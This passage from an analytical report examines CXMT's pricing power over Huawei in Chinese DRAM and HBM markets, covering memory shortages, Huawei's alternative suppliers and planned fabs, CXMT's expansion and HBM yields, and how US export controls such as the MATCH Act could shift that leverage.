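The new prices of Huawei's phones are calculated from the size of each increase. The same method gives an earlier price for the 950DT of between 167,000 yuan (250,000 ÷ 1.5) and 208,000 yuan (250,000 ÷ 1.2), as the size of the increase depended on the terms of each contract. Both the earlier price and the 250,000 yuan price are quotes for a product that Huawei had promised for the fourth quarter, so customers may have paid a different amount.

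Huawei's rivals did much the same. Xiaomi raised prices in August and raised them again for some phones on 1 September. The AI chip makers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made price increases similar to Cambricon's.

Huawei probably did not pass on the whole increase in memory costs to phone buyers. At the price per gigabit of a server module, the DRAM in a phone with 12 gigabytes (96 gigabits) would have cost about $48 in the third quarter of 2025 and $232 in July 2026, an increase of $184, or about 1,250 yuan. This is only a rough guide, because phone memory has its own prices and Huawei may have been using chips it had bought earlier. But it is consistent with industry estimates, cited by Yicai Global, that makers would earn lower margins on flagship phones in 2026 than in 2025 even if phone prices kept rising.

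Buyers of AI processors had less choice. American export controls keep Nvidia's best processors out of China, and Huawei is the largest domestic supplier to ByteDance, according to Reuters. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT cards in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). At the September quote, that order would cost 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, though a customer of that size would presumably negotiate. With demand that strong, Huawei could have raised its prices by more than its costs rose, and it may have been using its pricing power over customers as CXMT was over Huawei.

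### Why the price rises don't identify CXMT

If CXMT had charged Huawei far more for memory than it charged other phone makers, Huawei might have raised its phone prices by more than they did. In September, the price of Huawei's Mate 80 rose by a larger percentage than that of Honor's flagship Magic 8, but the price of Huawei's Enjoy 90 Pro Max rose by only about half as much as that of Honor's Power 2. These comparisons reveal little about what Huawei paid for memory, because the companies may have accepted different margins or held different amounts of stock, and the phones may contain different amounts of memory.

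Huawei's phone prices also reflect costs other than DRAM. Counterpoint expected the next generation of top phone processors to be much more expensive, and NAND flash prices had risen along with DRAM prices. CXMT's share of Huawei's phone memory is unknown. A person in the phone supply chain told Yicai that some of their company's phones used CXMT's chips, but CXMT did not answer the outlet's question about its share of the Android market.

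The AI cards are even weaker evidence of CXMT's pricing, because most of their memory cost is HBM. Reuters's sources blamed the increases on HBM that Chinese companies were buying through unofficial channels at several times the price paid elsewhere. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a broker in Shenzhen who put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a card used four units, its HBM would cost about $16,000, more than two-fifths of the $37,255 that Huawei was quoting for a 950DT. That quote had risen by $6,200 to $12,400 in two months. An increase of $1,550 to $3,100 per HBM unit would explain the rise without any contribution from CXMT.

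Huawei has named its HBM but not the company that makes it. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0. CXMT could be supplying some of the DRAM inside them, in which case its prices would matter for these chips too. But *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. So CXMT is unlikely to have caused most of the increase in Ascend prices. It could have had more effect on the prices of Huawei's complete servers, because they also need DDR5.

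### Buying foreign memory

American rules restrict Huawei more than most Chinese buyers of memory. The US put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and in 2020 it extended its export controls on the company to chips that foreign companies make with American technology, which all the large DRAM makers use. Samsung and SK Hynix therefore need an American licence to sell Huawei even ordinary DRAM, while Xiaomi can order the same chips without one. SK Hynix told The Information, a technology news site, that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, as Stan reported.

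A second set of controls, from December 2024, covers advanced HBM and applies to all of China, so Huawei is in much the same position on HBM as Cambricon or Alibaba. It is at a particular disadvantage in phone and server memory, which are also CXMT's main products.

This is the best reason to think that CXMT has leverage over Huawei. In the invented example from the first section, CXMT could charge Huawei $100 more for a module because Huawei's next-best source was more expensive than other buyers'. The American rules could create such a gap. A Chinese cloud company that CXMT turned down could ask Samsung, whose contract price for a 64-gigabyte module was about $1,240 in July. Huawei might have to buy from a reseller, and that month a Chinese online shop was asking about $2,750 for a module with Samsung or SK Hynix chips. The controls also apply to resale, so a supplier that knowingly sold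 such modules to Huawei would be taking a legal risk and might charge more because of it.

During a shortage, however, permission to buy from Samsung is worth less. 박 reported that the large makers' shift to HBM and server memory had left Chinese phone makers in general more dependent on CXMT. If Samsung had nothing to sell to Xiaomi, Xiaomi's alternatives were not much better than Huawei's. The rules will matter more when foreign makers have chips to spare, because other Chinese buyers, unlike Huawei, will then be able to leave CXMT.

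Foreign HBM still reaches China. According to Stan, The Information reported that Huawei has told some customers that a future processor, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei has also asked some customers to find the memory themselves, which moves the cost and legal risk to them and suggests that Huawei did not expect to have enough HBM of its own.

The report drew on smugglers, Huawei customers and others who know its supply chain. Samsung and SK Hynix said that they comply with the export rules. TechRadar, another technology site, criticised the report for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, so the size of this trade is unknown. HBM bought this way is expensive, and Washington could disrupt the trade at any time. The trade helps Huawei in bargaining mainly by setting a ceiling on CXMT's HBM price, which is very high at $4,000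 a unit, since Huawei would not pay CXMT more than the same performance costs on the unofficial market.

### The factory planned with SwaySure

In July DIGITIMES gave details of the DRAM plant that Huawei was rumoured to be planning in Shenzhen with SwaySure. The target was 140,000 wafers a month, starting with a 28-nanometre process. Открытые системы's *Huawei выходит на рынок памяти DRAM* (2026) compared this with about 500,000 wafers a month at Samsung and 250,000 at Micron. At its target, the plant would produce more than half as many wafers as Micron.

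Wafer counts exaggerate how much memory the plant would make. The figure in nanometres roughly describes the width of the smallest features on the chip, and DRAM makers fit more bits on a wafer by shrinking them. CXMT makes its DDR5 with features of around 16 nanometres. If the area of each memory cell shrinks with the square of the feature width, then:

bits per wafer at 28 nm ÷ bits per wafer at 16 nm = (16 ÷ 28)² ≈ 0.33

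The plant's 140,000 wafers would therefore hold about as many bits as 46,000 of CXMT's DDR5 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT was already processing 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

Chips with 28-nanometre features would also be large and use a lot of power, making them poorly suited to new phones or AI servers. Huawei could probably use them in routers and other telecoms equipment, where older types of DRAM are still common. It would then not need to buy those types elsewhere, but this would barely weaken CXMT's position in LPDDR5X and DDR5 until the plant moved to a newer process.

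*Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), a TechRadar article, presents the venture as a way for Huawei to secure HBM for its Ascend processors. This seems inconsistent with a 28-nanometre process, because HBM needs dense, efficient chips, but HBM could be a later aim. The article also repeats a claim that Huawei controls at least 11 chip factories through state-owned companies. Huawei denies this.

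The evidence for the plant is thin. TechRadar took the story from another trade site, Blocks & Files, which had drawn on media reports and analysts' posts. Открытые системы noted that the information came from insiders and the technology press, not from an announcement by Huawei. Several outlets published the story within about a week, but they may all have relied on the same few sources.

DIGITIMES's summary gives no opening date. CXMT took three years and three months from its founding to produce its first DDR4 chip, and at that pace a plant started in July 2026 would have its first product in autumn 2029. SwaySure could be faster if it already has working lines and experienced engineers. Открытые системы considers American sanctions a bigger obstacle than learning to make the chips. CXMT's history suggests that the learning is hard too, since in 2024, five years after its first product,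 the company was still selling its chips below cost.

A planned factory can affect negotiations before it opens. In the summer of 2026, CXMT was signing three- to five-year contracts with other customers, and a buyer that expects its own supply in 2029 can refuse to commit beyond that year. But Huawei needed chips in 2026, when the plan gave it no leverage. The plan may even have made CXMT less accommodating, since CXMT had little reason to give a discount to a customer preparing to compete with it.

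In *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, Li (2026) says the plant is meant to ease the shortage and reduce reliance on overseas suppliers. Huawei had reason to want that long before CXMT refused it anything, so the plant is not simply a response to CXMT's prices.

### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua has the advantage of already being in operation. Huxiu reported that it plans to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, about a sixth of the 350,000 that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to reach by the end of the year, but it may be producing much less. The company also made almost no progress for years while the industry moved from DDR4 to DDR5, so its first products are likely to be older types. Its acquittal in an American court did not by itself remove it from the Entity List, which makes it harder to buy the equipment it needs to catch up.

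WinFuture reported Huawei's part-ownership of Fujian Jinhua in the same article as the alleged passing of CXMT's test data, but did not give the size of the stake. Even if the stake exists, it may not get Huawei cheap memory. Alibaba's cloud business owns almost 4% of CXMT, and nothing suggests that it pays less as a result. Fujian Jinhua's other shareholders would lose money if it sold to Huawei below the market price during a shortage. A stake could instead help Huawei get a guaranteed volume of memory, and Huawei would receive a share of Fujian Jinhua's profit on those sales.

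If Fujian Jinhua reaches its planned capacity, it could start taking some of Huawei's orders for older memory from CXMT in 2027. This would reduce CXMT's pricing power only slightly, because CXMT has already been moving away from DDR4 and could use the same wafers to make DDR5 or phone memory for other customers.

### Huawei's own HBM

Huawei's HBM is already used in the 950PR, which customers have been buying since at least the start of 2026. Huawei has not explained what makes this memory proprietary. The DRAM chips in an HBM stack usually sit on a base chip that handles communication with the processor. Huawei could design the stack and the base chip, and have another company assemble them, without making any DRAM. It would still need DRAM chips, which could come from CXMT, a smaller Chinese maker or a stock of foreign chips.

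If Huawei controls only the design of its own-brand HBM, that HBM gives it no alternative to CXMT when bargaining unless another company can make the DRAM. The report that the 960DT will use mostly Korean memory also suggests that Huawei's own supply is limited.

Huawei will present its next, more ambitious design, a custom HBM, in February 2027 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, a leading chip design meeting in San Francisco, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). The conference paper's title gives the design 4,096 data connections. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that these connections are twice as dense as those in the HBM Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce.

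More connections could help Huawei get round China's weakness in making fast DRAM. The bandwidth of a stack, meaning the amount of data it can move each second, is:

bandwidth = number of data connections × speed of each connection

At the same conference, Samsung will present an HBM4E chip that runs at 17 gigabits a second per connection. Standard HBM4 has 2,048 connections, so a stack at that speed moves about 4.4 terabytes a second. With 4,096 connections, Huawei would need only 8.5 gigabits a second on each to match it. The slower speed is easier to reach for a DRAM maker that lacks the most advanced equipment.

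Huawei's design is hard to manufacture, though. It joins five whole wafers face to face with tiny copper contacts, then cuts them into stacks. Conventional HBM makers cut the wafers first, test the chips and stack only the good ones. Joining whole wafers means that a bad chip in any layer can ruin the stack. If 90% of the chips in each layer worked, about 59% of five-layer stacks would be good (0.9⁵). At 70%, only 17% would be. Spare circuits can rescue some of the faulty stacks, but the method still works best for a company that already makes DRAM with few defects.

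TechNode, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that it was unclear how close the design was to commercial production. Papers at this conference usually describe working chips, but making one working chip is far from making thousands a day in a factory. The design also needs DRAM wafers. CXMT is one candidate to supply them, as it will present its own research on joining wafers with copper contacts at the same conference. If CXMT supplies them, a better Huawei design would bring it more business rather than replace it.

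### CXMT's progress with HBM

CXMT has fallen behind its schedule for HBM. In October 2025 it planned to start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026, according to TechNode (2025). It had supplied Huawei with samples, and Wccftech described this as a step towards mass production that year. Mujtaba later reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT was struggling with the technology and had delayed mass production until the second half of 2026.

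At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making a more advanced product, HBM3E, in small quantities and planned to expand production in 2027. According to Yim's summary of the report for Reuters, several Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, were testing the memory and could use it in products that year if the tests went well.

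Huawei is not one of the two names on that list. The list was incomplete, so Huawei may also have been testing the memory, perhaps under the arrangement that had brought it HBM3 samples. Or CXMT may have given Huawei lower priority because of the dispute. The omission is not enough evidence for either explanation, but the list does show that CXMT had other potential customers for its HBM.

*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays the first figures on quality, which two people gave Reuters in October. Only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips met their specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT had sent customers a standard design and a revised one meant to improve the yield. One of the people expected limited production to start within two months, which suggests that the small quantities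 reported in August were mainly samples.

At those yields, CXMT has to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix would to get the same number of good ones. Reuters's figures are close to the overall yield of about 25% that SemiAnalysis had assumed for CXMT's HBM, but that estimate also accounts for stacks that fail during assembly. If Reuters's figures describe only the chips, and 70% of stacks survive assembly as SemiAnalysis assumes, the overall yield would be 14–21%.

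Estimates of how far CXMT trails its rivals are broadly similar. Five people told Reuters in July that it was two generations, or several years, behind. People familiar with the company later put the gap at three to five years, according to The Investor. SK Hynix has mass-produced HBM3E since 2024, and by mid-2026 both it and Samsung were sending customers samples of HBM4E, which is two versions later. Neil Shah of Counterpoint told The Investor that CXMT's HBM was "unproven at scale".

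The price of HBM in China can explain why CXMT would start producing it with most of its chips failing, when it could use the same wafers for very profitable DDR5. An HBM3E stack of eight 24-gigabit chips holds 192 gigabits. If CXMT could have made three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM from the same wafers, each stack takes the place of 576 gigabits. At Samsung's July price for server memory, about $2.42 a gigabit, that DRAM would have sold for $1,394. CXMT therefore earns more from HBM than from DDR5 if a stack sells for more than about $1,400 plus the cost of assembly.

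HBM had become less profitable than DDR5 outside China, but the broker's $4,000 price inside China was almost three times what CXMT would need for HBM to match DDR5's profit. CXMT's HBM would have to sell for less than $4,000 because it is slower than real HBM3E. CXMT may also need a higher price than that estimate, since at present yields it may give up more than three bits of DDR5 for every bit of HBM. The gap between the two prices leaves plenty of room for both adjustments. Government pressure to supply Chinese AI companies may also have influenced CXMT.

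### What better HBM from CXMT would mean for Huawei

CXMT and Huawei would also negotiate a price within the range of $1,400 to $4,000. If CXMT's HBM were as good as smuggled HBM and the two companies split the gain equally, a stack would cost Huawei $2,700. Huawei has good reason to want CXMT to succeed, because it would save $1,300 on each stack and have a lawful supply that Washington could not cut off simply by policing smugglers.

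Buying HBM from CXMT would make Huawei dependent on the company for a third kind of memory, after phone and server DRAM. HBM is harder to replace than the other two. DDR5 modules are largely interchangeable, but testing a new supplier's HBM with a processor takes months. If Huawei and CXMT agreed on a custom design, as SemiAnalysis expects, no other supplier would be making a compatible part.

If American officials stopped the unofficial trade in HBM after CXMT's production grew, Huawei would lose an alternative supply and the $4,000 ceiling would disappear. Huawei might then pay almost any price at which a finished Ascend card still made a profit. It would also lose the advantage of being one of very few customers for Chinese HBM, because Cambricon and T-Head would be competing for the same stacks. Alibaba, which owns T-Head, is a shareholder in CXMT.

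CXMT would also depend on Huawei. Huawei's Ascend processors could use a large part of CXMT's HBM output, and CXMT needs customers with advanced processors to find the faults in its designs. This dependence would matter most in a memory glut, when DDR5 sales would be a poor substitute for a large HBM order.

A second source would help Huawei more than anything else. If SwaySure or another Chinese maker could supply an equivalent stack for $2,000, Huawei would never pay CXMT more than that, and an equal split would bring CXMT's price down from $2,700 to $1,700. But CXMT plans to expand HBM3E production in 2027, while the Shenzhen plant, if it exists, may not even produce older memory until about 2029. So for at least two years, progress at CXMT would probably make Huawei's processors cheaper to build while making Huawei more dependent on CXMT.

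## How long CXMT's advantage could last

Huawei's own planned factories are unlikely to produce much memory before 2029, so CXMT will probably keep its advantage for as long as DRAM stays scarce in China. New plants at CXMT and its larger rivals or a fall in AI spending could end the scarcity. American export controls could prolong the scarcity by stopping CXMT from expanding.

### CXMT's planned plants

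Three people told Reuters that CXMT is building plants in Shanghai and Hefei and is talking to local authorities elsewhere about a third. The projects would bring its capacity to more than 600,000 wafers a month, and the first new output could arrive in 2027. Reuters called this more than double the current level, which implies that CXMT was processing fewer than 300,000 wafers a month in July. The increase would be about 70% from the 350,000 that SemiAnalysis expects by the end of 2026.

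Morgan Stanley's estimate is lower but for an earlier date. It thinks CXMT could reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15% of the world total, according to Chen. It also expects the number of bits CXMT ships to grow by 40% a year between 2025 and 2028, to about 2.7 times the 2025 level. Wafer capacity would reach about 1.9 times SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2025, so each wafer would have to yield some 45% more bits. That is plausible if CXMT moves most of its production to its newest process, which the company says makes at least 50% more chips per wafer than the previous one.

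A guest on a Goldman Sachs conference call projected that Chinese DRAM capacity will more than double by 2030, according to 华尔街见闻's *长鑫上市前，高盛紧急召开电话会* (2026). The guest was a former Samsung director who ran marketing and sales at CXMT until August 2024. 박 and others credit the projection to Goldman, but the bank's own analysts did not produce it. The guest expected CXMT's plants in Hefei, Shanghai and Beijing to be in full production by 2028, with a very large site adding output after that. The guest would know from experience how fast CXMT can build, but had left the company two years before the call.

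*China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* (Shilov, 2026) reported a more ambitious plan, which depends on a sixth very large factory. If 500,000 wafers a month is 15% of the world total, a 30% share would take a million even if no other company expanded after 2028. That is two-thirds more than Reuters's sources described, so the target looks out of reach on the plans reported so far.

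Forecasters also disagree about when CXMT will pass Micron. One of Reuters's sources said 2030. Shilov (2026), in *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*, relayed an estimate that CXMT would nearly match Micron's capacity in 2026 if it could get enough lithography machines. The 2030 forecast may account for Micron's new plants. Either way, wafer counts overstate CXMT's output relative to Micron's, because Micron gets more bits from each wafer.

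### When supply could catch up

CXMT is too small to end the shortage alone. SemiAnalysis put its share of world wafer capacity at 13% in 2025, which implies a world total of about 2 million wafers a month. Morgan Stanley's figures imply that the total will grow by about 1.3 million, to 3.3 million, in 2028. CXMT would supply roughly 235,000 of the increase, and the rest would have to come from Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and the smaller makers. SemiAnalysis and Morgan Stanley may count capacity differently, so the estimated increase is rough.

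Rißka reported in July, in *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail*, that DRAM makers planned to add a great deal of capacity by 2030 but would probably still fall short of demand. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected supply to stay tight beyond 2027, according to Liu (2026), in *Micron posts record revenue on AI surge*. Dell's chief executive has warned that the shortage could last until 2030, according to TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028*.

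The guest on the Goldman call expected prices to keep rising through 2027, though more slowly than in early 2026. Demand from AI companies was still strong in China and abroad. The guest doubted that the large makers would soon move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM.

Most of these people have a financial interest in predicting a long shortage. A shortage supports Micron's share price and gives its customers a reason to sign five-year contracts, while Dell sells more computers now if its customers expect higher prices later. The forecasts also assume that AI companies will keep buying at about the present rate. Forecasters badly underestimated the start of the boom and could just as easily miss its end. Still, none of these people expects supply to catch up before 2028, and a plant that opens in 2027 will take months to reach full output. Huawei is therefore unlikely to get much relief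 from new factories until 2028.

### The memory cycle

Memory shortages usually end in gluts because the makers plan their factories separately. Suppose the world is short of 100,000 wafers a month and each of four makers builds a plant for 50,000. Each plan is sensible on its own, but together they add 200,000 wafers a month, twice the shortfall. The makers have spent the construction money by the time the plants open, so each will keep its plant running as long as the price covers materials, power and labour. Production therefore stays high while prices fall.

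The last full cycle shows how quickly profits can disappear, as Micron's gross margin fell from 45% in 2022 to below zero in 2023. The table turns the price changes in CXMT's filings into a price level for the same period:

| Year | Change in CXMT's average price | Price level (2022 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 100 |
| 2023 | −43.5% | 57 |
| 2024 | +55.1% | 88 |
| 2025 | +33.7% | 117 |

Memory prices collapsed in 2023 and did not return to their 2022 level until 2025. Yet CXMT almost doubled the number of bits it sold in 2023 because it was expanding. It would probably do the same if the Shanghai and Hefei plants opened during a glut. It would then have far more chips to sell and would need large customers such as Huawei to buy them.

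If memory prices fell, CXMT would also suffer more than its rivals because its costs per bit are higher. *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (Ang, 2026) cites an analyst who puts the difference at 20–30%. That difference hardly matters when memory sells for several times what it costs to make. But if the price fell to $110 for memory that costs Samsung $100 to make, Samsung would still earn $10, while CXMT would lose $10–20.

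Long-term contracts could soften the next bust. The guest on the Goldman call expected them to cover more of the market and stabilize prices. But if a contract sets a minimum price, the buyer has a strong reason to renegotiate once the market price falls below it. Tencent's agreement could also expire in 2029, when CXMT may have much more capacity to fill.

### Dependence on Dutch machines

CXMT has the money to expand, from its profits and its July share offering, but it may not be able to buy the machines it needs. Lithography machines print chip patterns with light, and shorter wavelengths give finer lines. CXMT uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from the Dutch company ASML. The best of these are immersion machines, which shine the light through a layer of water to sharpen the pattern. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also use ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with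 less than a tenth of the wavelength. The Dutch government has withheld licences to export EUV machines to China since 2019.

A chipmaker without EUV can print fine patterns by splitting them across several DUV exposures. Each extra exposure adds steps, cost and chances for error, and takes up machine time that could be used for another wafer. CXMT therefore needs more DUV machines than a maker with EUV would for the same output. Ray Wang of SemiAnalysis told Reuters that further limits on lithography would be the biggest challenge for China's memory makers, because China is further behind in lithography machines than in other chipmaking equipment.

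CXMT is looking for ways round the problem. In October it said it had made working prototypes of a new cell layout, 4F2, which could in theory shrink each memory cell by a third without printing finer lines. The guest on the Goldman call expected progress in 2027 on 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells within a chip. Neither design would eliminate the need for lithography machines.

China may eventually make its own immersion DUV lithography machines. The Information reported in July that an unnamed Chinese company had begun manufacturing one, according to Ang. But Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that any chipmaker was using the best-known Chinese model in production. A machine also has to run reliably for months before a memory maker can build a factory around it, so domestic lithography is unlikely to determine how much CXMT produces in 2027.

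### American restrictions

The Pentagon put CXMT on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). The list does not stop anyone from selling machines to CXMT, but it makes American customers warier of buying from the company.

CXMT disputes the designation and sued the Pentagon on 28 August. *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) quotes a Shanghai lawyer, Mark Shi, who thinks the case will test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to justify a designation. Shi also pointed to recent rulings in which American judges examined the government's evidence against other Chinese companies.

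Being added to the Commerce Department's Entity List would do more damage. A US interagency committee approved CXMT for the list in 2025, but officials have held off. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) said the delay was because the Trump administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. There was no sign of a listing by early December.

YMTC's experience suggests that CXMT could survive being added to the US Entity List. YMTC, a flash-memory maker, has been on the list since 2022. It has since replaced about half of its equipment with Chinese machines, two people told Reuters, and by the second quarter of 2026 it ranked third in the world by NAND shipments. But NAND makers can raise output per wafer by stacking more layers of cells, which depends less on lithography. CXMT would find it harder to do the same with DRAM.

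As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to any chip plant in China, except existing plants that foreign companies still own and run. The bill also covers tools for making the vertical connections through a chip, which HBM makers need for stacking. According to Tom's Hardware, an amendment later removed another class of etching tool and left DUV lithography as the only countrywide ban.

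A separate part of the bill would stop suppliers from sending almost any item that contains American technology to plants owned by particular companies, including CXMT, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. It would also ban servicing, defined to include remote troubleshooting, software updates and training. TrendForce observed that controls would then apply to a machine throughout its working life. CXMT would find it harder to buy equipment for a less advanced plant and move it to another.

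Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department would impose American controls on their companies. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, controls on ASML could start between late May and late August 2027, just as CXMT was fitting out new plants.

That timetable may slip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to The Next Web, and supporters later tied it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of China chip measures for that package, but it did not name the MATCH Act. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks the proposal is too broad and may have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S.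 law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). If it does, the sponsors would have to introduce the bill again, because a new Congress meets in January.

The Dutch government is lobbying hard against the MATCH Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), and his trade minister planned talks in Washington. The Netherlands wants to make its own decisions about exports, and it also has money at stake because Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

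Delay helps CXMT because it can use the time to buy machines. The bill would require officials who ask for the extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling. Years of servicing would be much harder to stockpile than machines.

### Apple and Micron in Washington

Apple has told American officials that it needs Chinese memory and has sought assurances that CXMT will stay off the Entity List, two people told Reuters. On 30 July, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, compared memory prices to a "100-year flood" and said the company had little flexibility in its supply chain, according to Ang.

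That same day a group of senators, led by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Chuck Schumer, urged Apple to drop the idea, arguing that it would make the company dependent on a supplier with a Pentagon designation. Schumer is also a sponsor of the MATCH Act.

Micron has pressed lawmakers for tighter restrictions on CXMT and YMTC, including on their access to equipment. It also reportedly lobbied the US government against Apple's plan. The bill's sponsors argue on security grounds that chipmaking equipment supports China's military as well as its phone makers. Micron also has a commercial interest in the restrictions, because every plant CXMT fails to build leaves more of the future market to its rivals. The threat to Micron is still mostly in the future, though. Its chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, said in June that the two companies still sold the "overwhelming majority" of their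 output within China, Liu reported.

Neither Apple nor Micron answered Reuters's questions about its lobbying. Huawei could lose in the short run whichever company succeeds. Apple will compete with Huawei for CXMT's existing output if it gets the assurances it wants, and CXMT will have less new output to sell if Micron gets the restrictions it wants.

### What tighter controls would do to Chinese buyers

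A ban on new DUV machines would leave CXMT's existing plants running but might hold output near 350,000 wafers a month instead of 600,000. CXMT would sell less than it had planned, but Chinese buyers would keep competing for its chips. A ban on servicing would also reduce production at existing plants, because machines gradually stop working without repairs and spare parts. CXMT might then charge more for each chip but earn less in total.

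The controls would also weaken Huawei's alternatives. The MATCH Act names Huawei and extends to companies that have joint ventures or joint development agreements with it, so any company that partnered with it on a DRAM plant could lose access to the same equipment. The act covers Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment too, presumably including SiCarrier, so it would slow the development of domestic replacements.

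Laila Khawaja, research director at Gavekal Technologies, told Chen that she expects the Chinese and foreign memory markets to diverge. In that case, a glut abroad might not lower prices for Huawei, which, unlike Xiaomi, cannot buy from Samsung without an American licence. The table extends the first section's invented example of a server module, with Huawei and CXMT again splitting the gain equally.

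| Invented case | Another buyer would pay CXMT | Huawei's alternative costs | Huawei pays | A buyer free to import pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage everywhere | $1,250 | $1,700 | $1,475 | $1,375 |
| Glut everywhere | $280 | $400 | $340 | $290 |
| Glut abroad, controls limit CXMT | $600 | $900 | $750 | $300 |

In the last case, state-owned companies that cannot buy foreign memory bid up CXMT's limited output, and stricter enforcement makes resellers expensive. Huawei pays about half what it paid in the shortage, but its premium over a competitor that can import rises from 7% to 150%. CXMT would then have much more leverage over Huawei in particular, even though memory was cheaper. This result depends heavily on enforcement, because if resellers kept supplying Huawei at $400, it would buy from them, and CXMT would sell its modules to the state-owned companies.
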